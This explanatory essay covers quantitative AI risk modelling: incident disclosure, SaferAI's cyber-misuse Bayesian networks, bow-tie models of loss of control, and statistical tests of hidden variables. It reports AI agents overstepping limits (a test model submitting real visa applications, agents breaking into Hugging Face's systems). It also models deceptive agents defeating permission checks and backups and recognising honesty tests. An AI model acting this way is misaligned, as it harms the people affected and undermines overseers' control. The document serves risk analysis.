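AI developers have begun to disclose near misses. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one that Anthropic made public in October 2026. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. A month earlier, OpenAI had disclosed six new incidents and introduced a process for reporting safety problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six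 new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

Publicly reported near misses are a small part of what developers know about. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' Go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Not all of the episodes will be near misses, and nobody outside these groups can tell how many are. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide how, when and what to report.

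Reporting laws have not yet closed this gap. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that Californian officials said the break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. In October, a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately. Hoefer reports that it also appointed an official to design a process for doing so.

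Better reporting would improve estimates of how often near misses happen, but not of how likely one is to become a catastrophe. The outcomes of a few near misses are weak evidence of that likelihood. The department processed none of the 20 visa applications. If the applications had been independent, the upper 95% limit on the chance of the department processing one would be 14%. But the same fault produced all of them, so they are closer to one observation than to 20. The chance that a processed application would have seriously harmed anyone would also have to be guessed.

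A precursor analysis for the invented company might start with its log of 10,000 deployments, in which autonomous agents tried to delete a customer's database 40 times and a permission check blocked every attempt.

| Step | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| An agent tries to delete a customer's database | 0.004 | Log of blocked attempts |
| The permission check fails | 0.02 | Tests of the check |
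| The backup also fails | 0.10 | Expert judgment |

Multiplying the three figures gives 0.000008, or 1 in 125,000 deployments. This is far below the upper limit of 0.0003 that the rule of three gives for 10,000 deployments without a disaster, because it also uses information from near misses and tests. But if the experts' figure for the backup could be anything from 0.01 to 0.50, the result ranges from 1 in 1.25 million to 1 in 25,000.

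The hidden variable makes this worse. The experts may have been thinking of honest mistakes, in which a failed permission check has nothing to do with whether the backup fails. An agent that wants to destroy the data may get around both. Suppose 4 of the 40 attempts come from deceptive agents, which get past the check 11% of the time and defeat the backup in 80% of those cases. The other 36 get past the check 1% of the time, so the check's overall failure rate is still 2%. The chance of losing a database rises to about 1 in 26,000 deployments, nearly five times the first estimate, although neither the log nor the average test result has changed.

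Nuclear analysts have an advantage here too. Cooke and colleagues explain that most of the failure probabilities for reactor safety systems come from several hundred facility-years of experience, and that real incidents reveal dependencies between systems that a component-by-component model can miss. Even in nuclear analysis, the figures for human error are generic. AI developers have far less experience with each safeguard, and the agents that safeguards have to stop are constantly changing.

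The company could replace some of the judgment by running drills in which agents try to delete a copy of a database and the backup has to restore it. The drills would give a usable failure rate for honest mistakes, but they would be less informative about deceptive agents, which might behave differently in a drill. Touzet and colleagues think lab observations are unlikely to establish with certainty how AI systems behave elsewhere, and they list validated links between lab evaluations and real-world risk as a goal for future research.

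## AI risk models built so far and where their numbers come from

Some researchers have begun to connect AI evaluations to real-world harm, using expert judgment where nobody has measured the connection. The most detailed attempt comes from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes its method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

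In their paper on cyber thresholds, Jackson and colleagues use phishing (messages that trick people into giving away information or access) to show how a vague risk threshold could be turned into a Bayesian network. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) separates the chance that a system fails from the chance that the failure causes harm. Researchers have also modelled loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

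| Subject | Output | Main hidden variables | Numbers from data | Numbers from judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Expected yearly losses from one type of attack | Number of attackers, their attempts, success at each step | Past losses and attacks, benchmark scores | The effect of AI on every factor, and gaps in the past data |
| Phishing threshold | Probability that risk has reached a level such as "intolerable" | Share of attacks that use AI, attackers' skill | Attack counts, experiments, AI evaluations | How the variables affect one another, and what is intolerable |
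| Automation failures | Expected loss per decision | Failures that somebody caught in time | One company's loss | Almost everything else |
| Loss of control | Probability that it happens by a given date | The system's goals, its ability to evade control | Almost none | Almost everything |

### From a benchmark score to a yearly loss

SaferAI's method has six steps. Modellers choose a scenario, break it into factors, and estimate each factor without AI, which gives the baseline. They then choose a test result that indicates how capable an AI system is, ask experts how each factor changes with that result, and combine the answers by simulation. For cyberattacks, the factors are:

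expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 50 attackers each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $500,000 of damage, so the annual loss is $10 million. If AI raised each of these four factors by half, the loss would be about $51 million. Because the factors are multiplied together, modest effects on each can produce a large uplift (the increase in harm due to AI).

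The probability that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The modellers select these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods into 14 tactics. Each step either succeeds or fails, and the attack works only if they all succeed. Experts estimate the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. Seven steps with an 80% chance each give an overall chance of 21%. This method is enough to calculate the expected loss, but the network can't be used to calculate everything that a full Bayesian network could, such as how one step's success changes the probability of another's.

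The network represents AI capability with scores on two benchmarks, which the researchers chose from about two dozen cyber benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws but no reliable difficulty ranking, so the researchers combined four rankings made by language models and had an expert check part of the result. An AI system's score on each benchmark is the hardest task it can complete, and arrows in the network run from that score to the attack steps and other factors that the researchers linked to the benchmark.

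In the invented company's model, the honesty test was a child of the hidden variable it measured. SaferAI instead makes the test result a parent and has no separate variable for capability. Experts don't have to define capability, but the model equates it with the score. A system that solves one hard puzzle by luck is then modeled as better at every attack step linked to that benchmark.

### What the baseline already contains

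The baseline figures come from police and government agencies, security companies, news media and case studies, mostly from the previous two or three years. Success rates for individual steps are especially scarce because attackers publish little, mostly about attacks that worked, and victims can report only the attacks they notice. One specialist reviewed each baseline model, and the researchers usually accepted any changes the specialist suggested. They acknowledge that reviewers who see a finished model may stay close to its numbers.

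SaferAI treats the baseline as the investor treated years without Grexit. It assumes that AI gave attackers no real help in causing the recorded losses. Setting the benchmark variable to "no useful AI" therefore returns the baseline, as it should. If the modeller instead sums out the benchmark variable, giving some probability to capable AI, the expected loss will generally differ from the recorded loss. This difference is correct only if AI contributed nothing to the recorded losses.

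The researchers argue that this is roughly true because criminals had not widely adopted AI when most of the data were collected. In May 2024, GPT-4o could solve only 12.5% of the hacking puzzles in Cybench. But writing a convincing phishing email requires much less skill than solving one of these puzzles, so AI may have helped some attackers before it did well on Cybench. If so, the risk model would count that help twice, once in the baseline and again as uplift.

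The modeller can correct for this with an estimate of how many attackers already used AI:

loss without AI = recorded loss / (1 − share using AI + share using AI × uplift)

Suppose recorded losses are $100 million a year and experts think AI triples the losses an attacker causes. If 10% of attackers already used AI when those losses were recorded, the annual loss would be about $83 million with no AI use and $250 million if every attacker used it. Ignoring the existing use would put the second figure at $300 million. If half of attackers already used AI, the loss with every attacker using it would be $150 million.

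The models assume that every attacker has a capable AI system without working safeguards and that defenders don't respond, so even with a sound baseline they don't forecast next year's losses. SaferAI suggests multiplying the result by the probability that attackers can get access to such a system, but left this step out because determined attackers could already get around safeguards.

These assumptions make the models harder to test. Murray and colleagues see one advantage of numerical models as their ability to fail visibly. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and yearly losses hardly change, someone should review the model. But if only 20% of attackers adopt AI, a true tenfold uplift would raise total losses by a factor of 2.8, and better defences could offset much of that increase. A forecast that turns out too high could therefore mean that the experts overestimated AI's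 effect on attacks or that the modellers overestimated its adoption. Measuring adoption separately would help distinguish the two.

The method also works less well for attacks that haven't happened yet. If no amateur has ever tried to sabotage a nuclear plant, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. Experts would have to estimate the number of attackers directly. SaferAI says that completely new kinds of attack need a different approach.

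### What the panels estimated

To estimate uplift, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The nine experts worked on one scenario, in which criminals use ransomware to lock a smaller company's files and demand payment. Each expert had to estimate ten factors for each of five benchmark tasks, making 50 estimates per round, with ranges and reasons. There were two rounds, and the experts discussed their disagreements in between.

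For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts with different backgrounds. It gave one round of estimates, because a second round had not improved them in early experiments. One human expert then checked the estimates for implausible values.

The researchers fitted a Beta distribution to each estimated probability. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they used a stretched Beta distribution called PERT, whose mean is:

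mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

The simulation picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times gives a range for the yearly loss. Because each run uses only one expert's distributions, the estimates of an expert who is pessimistic about every factor lead to some very high simulated losses. Mixing answers from different experts in a single run would hide much of their disagreement.

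The researchers ran the models for the best AI systems of October 2025 and for a hypothetical system that could complete every benchmark task. The table gives the October 2025 results, based on the language model's estimates.

| Scenario | Expected loss compared with the baseline | Notable result |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing by an amateur | Higher | The largest increase of the nine |
| Data theft with bought passwords | Higher | More attacks, but no better chance of success |
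| Stealing and selling access to companies | Higher | Better chance of success |
| Overloading a company's website | Higher | Better chance of success |
| Ransomware, smaller companies | Higher | More attackers and more successful attacks |
| Ransomware, large companies | Lower | Lower estimated ransom |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure | Higher | Successful attacks rise more than for large infrastructure |
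| Sabotage of large infrastructure | Higher | Little help with sophisticated methods at this level |
| Espionage by a leading state | Lower | All four factors fell |

Expected losses rose again when the AI system could complete every task. In the models, AI did not generally help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main source of change, partly because the language model predicted that frequent attackers would attract the police and run short of infrastructure.

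The benchmarks give the least support to the largest increase, which is for phishing. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests the ability to deceive people. The language model's rationale for its estimates was that AI can already write personalised emails and gather information about targets. This is plausible, but it doesn't depend on a system's benchmark scores.

The two decreases are also suspect. The language model's stated reason was that current AI tools would mislead expert attackers and slow them down. But the researchers found that its ranges were also narrower and more symmetric than the baseline ranges, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. Suppose the baseline damage is most likely $150,000, with a range of $50,000 to $1 million. The PERT mean is $275,000. If the language model's estimate has the same best guess but a range of $100,000 to $200,000, the mean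 falls to $150,000. AI then appears to reduce the damage by 45%, although nobody has claimed that it has any effect. If the same thing also happened to the numbers of attackers and attempts, the expected loss would fall by 84%.

An AI system that changes nothing should leave the expected loss at its baseline, but in these models it may not. Modellers could fix this by asking for a multiplier instead of a new value and applying it to the whole baseline distribution. A multiplier of 1 would then return the baseline exactly. The same narrowing probably also lowers the estimated uplift in some of the other scenarios, where increases in other factors hide the effect.

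The only direct comparison with human experts is another reason for caution. On ransomware against smaller companies, the language model's probabilities were close to the human ones, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because these quantities are multiplied together, putting the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage each 55% below the human figures would make the total 11 times lower. The human panel did estimate far larger increases in total risk, possibly more than ten times the language model's.

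The human panel may still be wrong. Its average estimated loss was higher than at least three quarters of the results, so a minority of very high values raised it a lot. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they should if they take disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline, and another expert gave the same estimate for all five benchmark tasks.

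SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers and says the models are more useful for comparisons, such as where defenders should concentrate. Comparing factors within a scenario seems reasonable if the same estimators treated each one similarly, but comparing scenarios is riskier because the artefact from narrow ranges is largest where the baseline was most skewed.

### When a benchmark saturates

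GPT-4o scored 12.5% on Cybench in May 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 20% by early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55% by October. Cyber benchmarks of this kind have since saturated, meaning that AI systems can solve nearly all the tasks and the benchmarks no longer distinguish between systems.

SaferAI's models have a row for the case in which the AI system can complete the hardest task. Once a system reaches that point, the score stays in its highest state however much systems improve, so the estimated risk stops rising. Suppose experts imagine a system that can only just complete the hardest task and give it a 60% chance of succeeding at each of seven attack steps. It completes the attack 2.8% of the time. A later system with an 80% chance at each step completes it 21% of the time, but the network gives both systems 2.8%. New benchmark results can't reveal the error, because both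 systems score 100%.

Replacing the benchmark with a harder one takes a lot of work, because experts have to estimate every factor again for the new tasks. Another solution is to add capability as a hidden variable, with arrows to both the benchmark scores and the attack steps. Experts would estimate only once how the attack steps depend on capability, and each new benchmark would be another indicator of capability. SaferAI mentions hidden variables as a way to combine several benchmarks, and they would also help with saturation.

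A new benchmark has to be on the same scale as the old one. Modellers can link the two only if some systems have taken both and scored neither 0 nor 100% on either, so they need to introduce the harder benchmark before the old one saturates. If they wait too long, a perfect score on the old benchmark shows only that a system's capability is above some level, and experts have to guess how far above.

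A hidden variable would also handle systems that solve a hard task but fail an easier one. SaferAI's models record only the hardest task completed, so the researchers had to approximate in such cases. An item-response model would use all the successes and failures.

### Turning a threshold into variables

Jackson and colleagues started from the safety thresholds that AI companies publish, many of which depend on undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant". A few use numbers. The company Magic refers to a tenfold reduction in the cost of certain attacks, and an early OpenAI framework suggested a doubling of an attacker's productivity, though OpenAI later dropped that figure.

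They also object to companies measuring a new model's risk against existing AI instead of a world without it. If five successive models each add 20% to the risk of the one before, each increase looks small, but the risk ends up about 2.5 times as high as it started.

Their sample threshold concerns AI that changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can adapt, or that causes a rapid or dramatic shift in the threat. To make this measurable, they break it into variables. For phishing, these include how realistic the messages are, how well attackers choose and study their targets, how much of the work they automate, how many attacks they make, and how good the countermeasures are. One variable, the increase in phishing due to AI, has four possible states.

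Some of these variables have good data. In one cited experiment, 54% of people clicked on links in phishing messages that AI had written and targeted automatically. The same share clicked on links in messages from human experts, and 12% clicked on links in traditional phishing messages. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97.25% of phishing messages without any false alarms. An industry group counted 1,130,393 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, about four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020.

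None of these figures isolates the effect of AI on phishing. The count of attacks includes growth from every other cause over five years. The 54% applies to messages written with AI and the 97.25% to a detector, but neither figure shows how many such messages there are or how many organisations use such a detector.

The rule that hidden causes must add up to the recorded total can connect some of these numbers. Suppose a company finds that its employees click on 15% of phishing messages. If AI messages achieve 54% and the rest achieve 12%, the share written with AI must be (15 − 12) / (54 − 12), or about 7%. An expert who says that half of all phishing already uses AI this well would have to explain why the click rate isn't 33%. (The company's employees may of course be more careful than the people in the experiment.)

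No such check exists for the network's final output. Jackson and colleagues suggest states such as "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable", but nobody records how often cyber risk has been intolerable. They consider what counts as intolerable a question for society, which statistics can't settle. The network would be easier to test if its output were something countable, such as losses reported to the FBI. In 2024, the FBI received 193,407 phishing complaints, with reported losses of over $70 million. A government could then decide separately how much loss it would accept.

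Jackson and colleagues present the phishing case as an illustration of how to build a network, not as a definitive threshold. They warn that there may be too little data to complete a complex network, and that security companies have a reason to exaggerate the threats their products address. The later workshop report by Jackson and colleagues also lists the number of probabilities among the limits on scaling up Bayesian networks.

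### Separating failures from harm

When AI causes harm by mistake, better oversight may have been able to stop the mistake from having consequences. Srivastava and Sah therefore divide the expected loss from each decision into three parts:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure and level of automation) × average loss when harm occurs

In a made-up example, a bank's AI system handles 1,000 credit applications a month and makes errors in 3% of them. If the bank automates nearly everything, 85% of errors go through at an average cost of $50,000 each, so it loses $1,275,000 a month. If human reviewers let only 15% of errors through, it loses $225,000 a month, so the reviewers would be worth employing even at $100,000 a month.

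The invented company's log contains harmful incidents but not the failures that someone caught, so it shows only the product of the first two parts. Different combinations of values for those two parts can give the same rates.

| Explanation | Mode | Failure rate | Failures that cause harm | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors catch failures | Supervised | 1% | 10% | 0.001 |
| Supervisors catch failures | Autonomous | 1% | 50% | 0.005 |
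| Autonomous jobs are harder | Supervised | 0.5% | 20% | 0.001 |
| Autonomous jobs are harder | Autonomous | 2% | 25% | 0.005 |

The recorded rates are the same in both cases, but the advice to the company differs. If supervisors catch failures, supervising the autonomous agents would prevent 40 of their 50 incidents. If the autonomous jobs are harder, it would prevent only 10. Srivastava and Sah exclude the second explanation by assuming that automation doesn't affect the failure rate. They recognise that this assumption may be false and recommend logging failures that people catch before harm occurs. The company would find 90 such failures among its supervised deployments in the first case and 40 in the second.

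Srivastava and Sah's only real example shows how easily the terms in their formula can be misestimated. In 2012, an error in new software cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. They rate the firm's automation at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 and put its maximum exposure at $500 million. They then calculate the probability of failure from the loss, solving 440 = P(failure) × 0.9 × 500, and conclude that the deployment had about a 98% chance of failing.

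This doesn't follow, because the $440 million is what the firm lost once the failure had happened, not its average loss over all the software it might have deployed. It's like concluding from a house fire that the house had been almost certain to burn down. The calculation also treats the automation rating as the probability that a failure causes harm, but a rating of 0.9 needn't mean a 90% chance of harm.

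If the true chance of failure were 1 in 1,000, the expected loss per deployment would be $450,000. Oversight that cut the chance of harm after a failure from 0.9 to 0.15 would save $375,000, not the $366 million that their figures imply. The reduction is 83% in both cases because the failure probability cancels out. A modeller could therefore use the framework to compare forms of oversight without knowing how often a system fails, but would need that rate to decide how much to spend on them.

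Srivastava and Sah leave empirical testing of their framework to future work. They estimate that testing would require data on over 500 incidents, including at least 75 from systems with little automation, and the number of deployments that the incidents came from. Public incident datasets don't include the number of deployments. The framework assumes that harm requires a failure, so it doesn't cover misuse, where the system does what its user wants.

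### Models of loss of control

Murray and colleagues designed their method to cover loss of control too, but have done most of their testing on cyberattacks. Modellers have no past losses from which to build a baseline for loss of control, but they have tried to estimate its probability with bow-tie diagrams and Bayesian networks. They took most of the numbers from expert surveys, published arguments and their own judgment.

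A bow-tie diagram has the feared event in the middle. On the left are the threats that could cause it, each with barriers that might stop it, and on the right are the possible consequences, with further barriers. The probability of the event is the sum over the threats:

P(event) = sum of (probability of the threat × probability that all its barriers fail)

In an invented example, a diagram shows four threats, such as a system that hides its goals or one that disables its off switch. Each threat has a 20% chance of arising and faces two barriers that each fail half the time, so each contributes 5% and the total is 20%.

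To allow for uncertainty, the modeller replaces each number with a range and runs a simulation. Suppose each threat has a probability of 10% to 30% and each barrier fails 30% to 70% of the time, with the middle values most likely. If the simulation draws every number independently, 90% of the results are between about 15% and 25%. That range is surprisingly narrow given that every input is a guess. It is narrow because a high draw for one threat tends to offset a low draw for another.

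But the experts' errors probably don't offset one another. If controlling AI is harder than they think, all the barriers are likely to be weaker than they think. When the simulation moves all the numbers up or down together, the 90% range is about 7% to 44%. Both simulations use the same best guesses, so the first one's range is narrower only because it assumes the errors are independent.

The list of threats can also inflate the total estimate. A system might hide its goals in order to disable its off switch, and the diagram would then count one event as two. If the modeller splits a threat into two and experts give each about the same probability as the original, the estimate rises without any new information. In the invented company's model, the 50 recorded incidents limited how much harm all the hidden causes could explain together, but an event that has never happened has no recorded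 incidents to limit the total.

A Bayesian network can represent shared causes that a simple sum or product misses. Suppose loss of control requires a system to have harmful goals and to be able to evade control. Both require an advanced design, which has a 60% chance of existing by some date. Given such a design, each has an independent 70% chance. The probability of both is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 29%. Multiplying their overall probabilities, which are 42% each, would give 18%.

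The network is an improvement if the shared cause is real, but it is no evidence that the 60% and 70% are right, because summing out the hidden variables returns the experts' own opinion of how likely loss of control is. No loss of control has happened so far, which sets some upper limit on the risk from past systems but is weak evidence about more capable ones.

Developers can still compare parts of such a model with data. They can measure how often a system tries to get past a permission check, or how often a monitor detects the attempt, though a system may behave differently during testing. Broad categories may suit the parts they can't measure better than exact probabilities. Murray and colleagues describe a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) to place risks in bands that span orders of magnitude. The range of 7% to 44% from the invented bow-tie would fit that format better than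 a single estimate of 20%.

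## Testing whether the experts' structure is wrong

Unlike modellers of loss of control, the invented company can check its model against recorded incidents. But a good match is not evidence for the hidden part of the model, because the method of Constantinou and colleagues guarantees that match. The table shows two versions of the model for autonomous agents.

| | 2% version | 10% version |
|---|---|---|
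| Prior for deceptive intent | 2% | 10% |
| Harm rate with deceptive intent | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Harm rate without it | 0.00306 | 0.00333 |
| Incidents caused by deceptive agents | 20 | 20 |
| All incidents per 10,000 deployments | 50 | 50 |

The log fits both versions equally well. But to prevent the 20 incidents, the company would have to find and withdraw 200 agents if the 2% version is right and 1,000 if the 10% version is right.

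To test the hidden part, the company needs to check the model's predictions against recorded data that nobody used to set the probabilities. It can do this by adding each agent's honesty test result to the log. The improved test catches 80% of deceptive agents and flags 5% of the others, so the 2% version predicts 650 flagged agents and the 10% version predicts 1,250. These totals are easy to tell apart, provided the test's error rates are right.

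The flags also help to show whether intent affects harm at all. If deceptive agents caused 20 of the 50 incidents, about 17 or 18 of the 50 agents involved should have failed the test. If intent has no effect, only about 3 should have. (The comparison needs agents that failed the test and still went into use, so it won't work if the company withdraws every agent that fails.)

### Independences that the diagram implies

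Every arrow missing from a network implies an independence that data might contradict. To find these independences, the modeller traces each path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A common cause or an intermediate step leaves a path open unless the modeller holds it fixed. A common effect blocks the path unless the modeller holds fixed that effect or something it causes. If every path is blocked, the two variables should be independent given the variables held fixed.

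In the company's network, the only path from mode to the honesty test runs through harm and intent. Mode and intent both affect harm, so harm blocks this path, and the test should flag about 650 agents per 10,000 in each mode. Suppose it flags only 500 per 10,000 supervised agents. The gap of 150 is more than four times its standard error of about 33, so chance is a poor explanation. Either deceptive intent is rarer among supervised agents or the test works differently for them, and either way the network is missing an arrow. If instead 1% of supervised agents had deceptive intent, the test would flag about 575 per 10,000, and the company would detect this smaller difference only about 60% of the time.

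We can't directly test a claim that two variables are independent when a hidden variable is held fixed, but such claims can imply others that involve only recorded variables. *Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies* (Jeong, Ejaz and colleagues, 2024) gives an example diagram with seven recorded variables and three hidden ones. The diagram implies 753 independences among the recorded variables, but most follow from others, so five tests are enough. If we kept only the original claims that don't require holding a hidden variable fixed, we would have two tests, and data from a very different diagram could pass both.

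If experts draw an arrow between every pair of variables, their diagram has no testable implications. *Drawing and Analyzing Causal DAGs with DAGitty* (2015), the manual for a program that lists a diagram's testable implications, notes that diagrams with fewer arrows are generally easier to falsify. A failed test also shows where the problem is, which *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) describes as an advantage over a single score for overall fit.

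A modeller who runs many of these tests has to decide how many failures to accept. At the usual 5% significance level, about 5% of true claims should fail by chance, but failure rates on real data are higher. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (Eulig, Mastakouri et al., 2023) reports rates of 8% for a widely accepted diagram of protein signalling, 50% for a widely accepted diagram of car fuel consumption, and 22% for a diagram of cloud services based on which service calls which. Unrecorded common causes can raise the rate, and so can statistical tests that reject true claims too often.

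They therefore compare each diagram with copies that have shuffled variable names. If many shuffled copies fail no more tests than the original, the experts' placement of the variables is no better than random. All three diagrams passed. Diagrams from simulated experts who knew the arrows among 80% of the variables or fewer, and guessed the rest, did not pass on average. The method can't help the company yet, because the company's network has only three recorded variables and one testable independence, which a third of all shuffles leave unchanged.

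### When two tests agree too often

With several tests for the same hidden variable, the company can check whether that variable explains all the agreement between them. The covariance of two tests measures how much more often agents fail both than they would if the results were unrelated:

covariance = P(fails both) − P(fails the first) × P(fails the second)

If intent is the only thing the tests share, this has a simple form, which Zwiernik and Smith (2009), in *Implicit inequality constraints in a binary tree model*, use for networks of yes/no variables:

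covariance = prior × (1 − prior) × d₁ × d₂

Here d is the difference between a test's failure rates for deceptive and honest agents. With four tests, A to D, we can pair them off in three ways and multiply the covariances. Each product contains the same four differences, so all three must be equal:

cov(A,B) × cov(C,D) = cov(A,C) × cov(B,D) = cov(A,D) × cov(B,C)

This is the tetrad constraint. *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who argued in 1904 that one general ability explained why pupils' marks in Classics, French, English and mathematics rose and fell together. The equations contain only recorded quantities, so the company can check them without knowing the prior or the tests' error rates.

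Suppose it gives four honesty tests to 10,000 autonomous agents and gets these results.

| Pair of tests | Agents that fail both | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 153 | 0.0110 |
| A or B with C or D (each of the four pairs) | 105 | 0.0066 |
| C and D | 125 | 0.0090 |

Based on the covariances of the other pairs, the covariance of C and D should be 0.0066² / 0.0110, or about 0.0040. Since 590 agents fail each of these two tests, about 75 should fail both. In fact, 125 fail both, which is more than a single hidden variable can explain.

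A missing common cause could explain why two tests agree more often than the experts' network predicts. In these invented data, 200 agents have deceptive intent, and tests C and D use a similar scenario. Half of the agents recognise the scenario and pass both tests, and the other half fail both. Each test still catches 50% of the agents, but 100 fail both, compared with the 50 expected if the results were independent. Evaluation awareness therefore belongs in the network as a second parent of C and D, alongside deceptive intent.

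The constraint alone would not have led the company to this explanation. One of its equalities still holds, the one between the two products that don't include cov(C,D). According to *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012), this pattern arises when one hidden variable causes two of the indicators and another causes the other two. The pattern doesn't show what the second variable is, and an LLM judge that confuses the same honest agents in both C and D could produce the same excess.

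The company can distinguish these two explanations by checking how many of the 50 or so extra agents that fail both C and D also fail A or B. If the extra agents are deceptive and didn't recognise the scenario, about 48 should. If they are honest but confuse the judge, only about 5 should. The company could then remove the clues that identify C and D as tests and run both tests again.

Three tests provide just enough frequencies to fit the model, with none to spare for testing its structure, but they still allow a limited check. Zwiernik and Smith note that if a single yes/no variable is behind all three results, the product of the three covariances can't be negative. The structure must therefore be wrong if agents that fail A are more likely to fail B, and agents that fail B are more likely to fail C, but agents that fail A are less likely to fail C. Zwiernik and Smith also explain why fitting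 a model with the wrong structure often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1.

The covariances don't use all the information in four tests. The modeller can also arrange the 16 frequencies in a four-by-four table, with a row for each combination of results from A and C and a column for each combination from B and D. According to *Algebraic Statistics in Model Selection* (2012), if one yes/no variable explains all the dependence among the tests, the determinant of every three-by-three part of the table is zero.

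The tetrad constraint needs more care when the hidden variable is a continuous one such as capability. Ying and colleagues show that it can fail even when one hidden variable explains everything, if some scores don't rise in a straight line with that variable. Benchmarks that saturate have this property. Their generalised test first transforms two of the scores so that they respond to the hidden variable in the same way as a third. All three should then have the same average at each value of the fourth. Applied to survey answers about four kinds of dishonest behaviour, it supported a single common factor, which they interpret as honesty. (A yes/no variable avoids the problem, because a straight line can always join two points.)

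Repairing a failed model is harder than finding the failure. *Dependent Latent Class Models* (2022) points out that adding enough states to the hidden variable always removes the leftover agreement, because each pattern of results can have its own state. Four yes/no tests have 16 possible patterns, so a model with 16 states can fit any data from them, and a perfect fit would not be evidence that the model is right.

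The choice of repair can also affect the results. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) cites a finding by Albert and Dodd that models with different extra dependences can fit equally well but give different estimates of the tests' accuracy. In *MetaBayesDTA* (2022), a model of a dementia questionnaire fitted better when it allowed the questionnaire and the reference tests to agree for reasons other than the disease. But the data couldn't determine all of this model's probabilities, so the analysts had to assume that the reference tests performed equally well in every study.

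### Predicting each result from the others

A posterior predictive check can look for many kinds of error at once. The modeller simulates many datasets from the fitted network, drawing its probabilities from their ranges, and sees whether the real data would be unusual among them. The network can fail this check only if the modeller compares something they didn't fit, so comparing the number of incidents would be pointless here.

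Williamson, Almond and Mislevy (2013), in *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables*, tried a similar check on an invented network for assessing doctors, with four hidden abilities and five recorded outcomes, one for each patient. They simulated 1,000 doctors from the correct network and then introduced one error at a time into the network. For each doctor, they predicted each patient's outcome from the other four and scored how surprising the actual outcome was. They compared the average score with scores from data that the faulty network had generated.

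With 50 doctors, the check found none of the errors. With 100, it found a missing hidden ability and a missing strong arrow. It found wrong probabilities for a hidden ability only with 500, and it missed an unnecessary weak arrow even with 1,000. The patient most closely connected to the error was nearly always the first to show a problem. But patients in correct parts of the network sometimes showed problems too, because the predictions for them used results from the faulty part.

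The same approach would locate the problem with C and D. Of the company's 10,000 agents, about 65 fail A, B and D. Nearly all of these are deceptive, so a network without evaluation awareness predicts that half of them, about 32, will fail C, but about 64 do. A surprise score would not flag these agents, because passing and failing are equally surprising when the prediction is 50%. The modeller should therefore also compare predicted and actual counts.

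*Model Criticism in Latent Space* (2017) proposes inferring the hidden values from the data and checking whether they are distributed as the model assumes. If the company's model is right, the average probability of deceptive intent across all agents should still be about 2% after one honesty test. If the test flags 1,250 agents instead of 650, the average rises to about 3.5%. Either the 2% prior is too low or the test raises more false alarms than the company thought.

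### Conflict between sources of evidence

An expert's prior also implies a prediction about the data. The expert who was 90% sure that supervised agents cause harm in 0.3% to 0.5% of deployments was in effect predicting about 40 incidents in the log. Allowing for the expert's uncertainty and for chance, the probability of 10 or fewer incidents was about 0.001%. After the correction for overconfidence, that probability was about 0.7%.

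A probability this small indicates that the expert and the log conflict, but not which one is wrong. The Data Agreement Criterion gave different results for the corrected opinion depending on its benchmark, while this calculation doesn't need a benchmark. Neither method can test the experts' harm rate for deceptive agents from the log alone.

Findings about a single agent can conflict as well. The computer scientist Finn Jensen proposed measuring this by comparing how likely the findings are separately with how likely they are together:

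conflict = log(P(finding 1) × P(finding 2) × … / P(all the findings together))

The conflict measure is the log of the product of the findings' separate probabilities divided by their joint probability under the model. Findings with a common cause usually support each other, which makes the measure negative. A positive value suggests that the findings don't fit together under the model. For example, suppose 2% of agents are deceptive, and two tests with independent errors each flag 80% of deceptive agents and 5% of the others. If an agent fails test A and passes test B, the measure is log(0.065 × 0.935 / 0.04975), or about 0.20.

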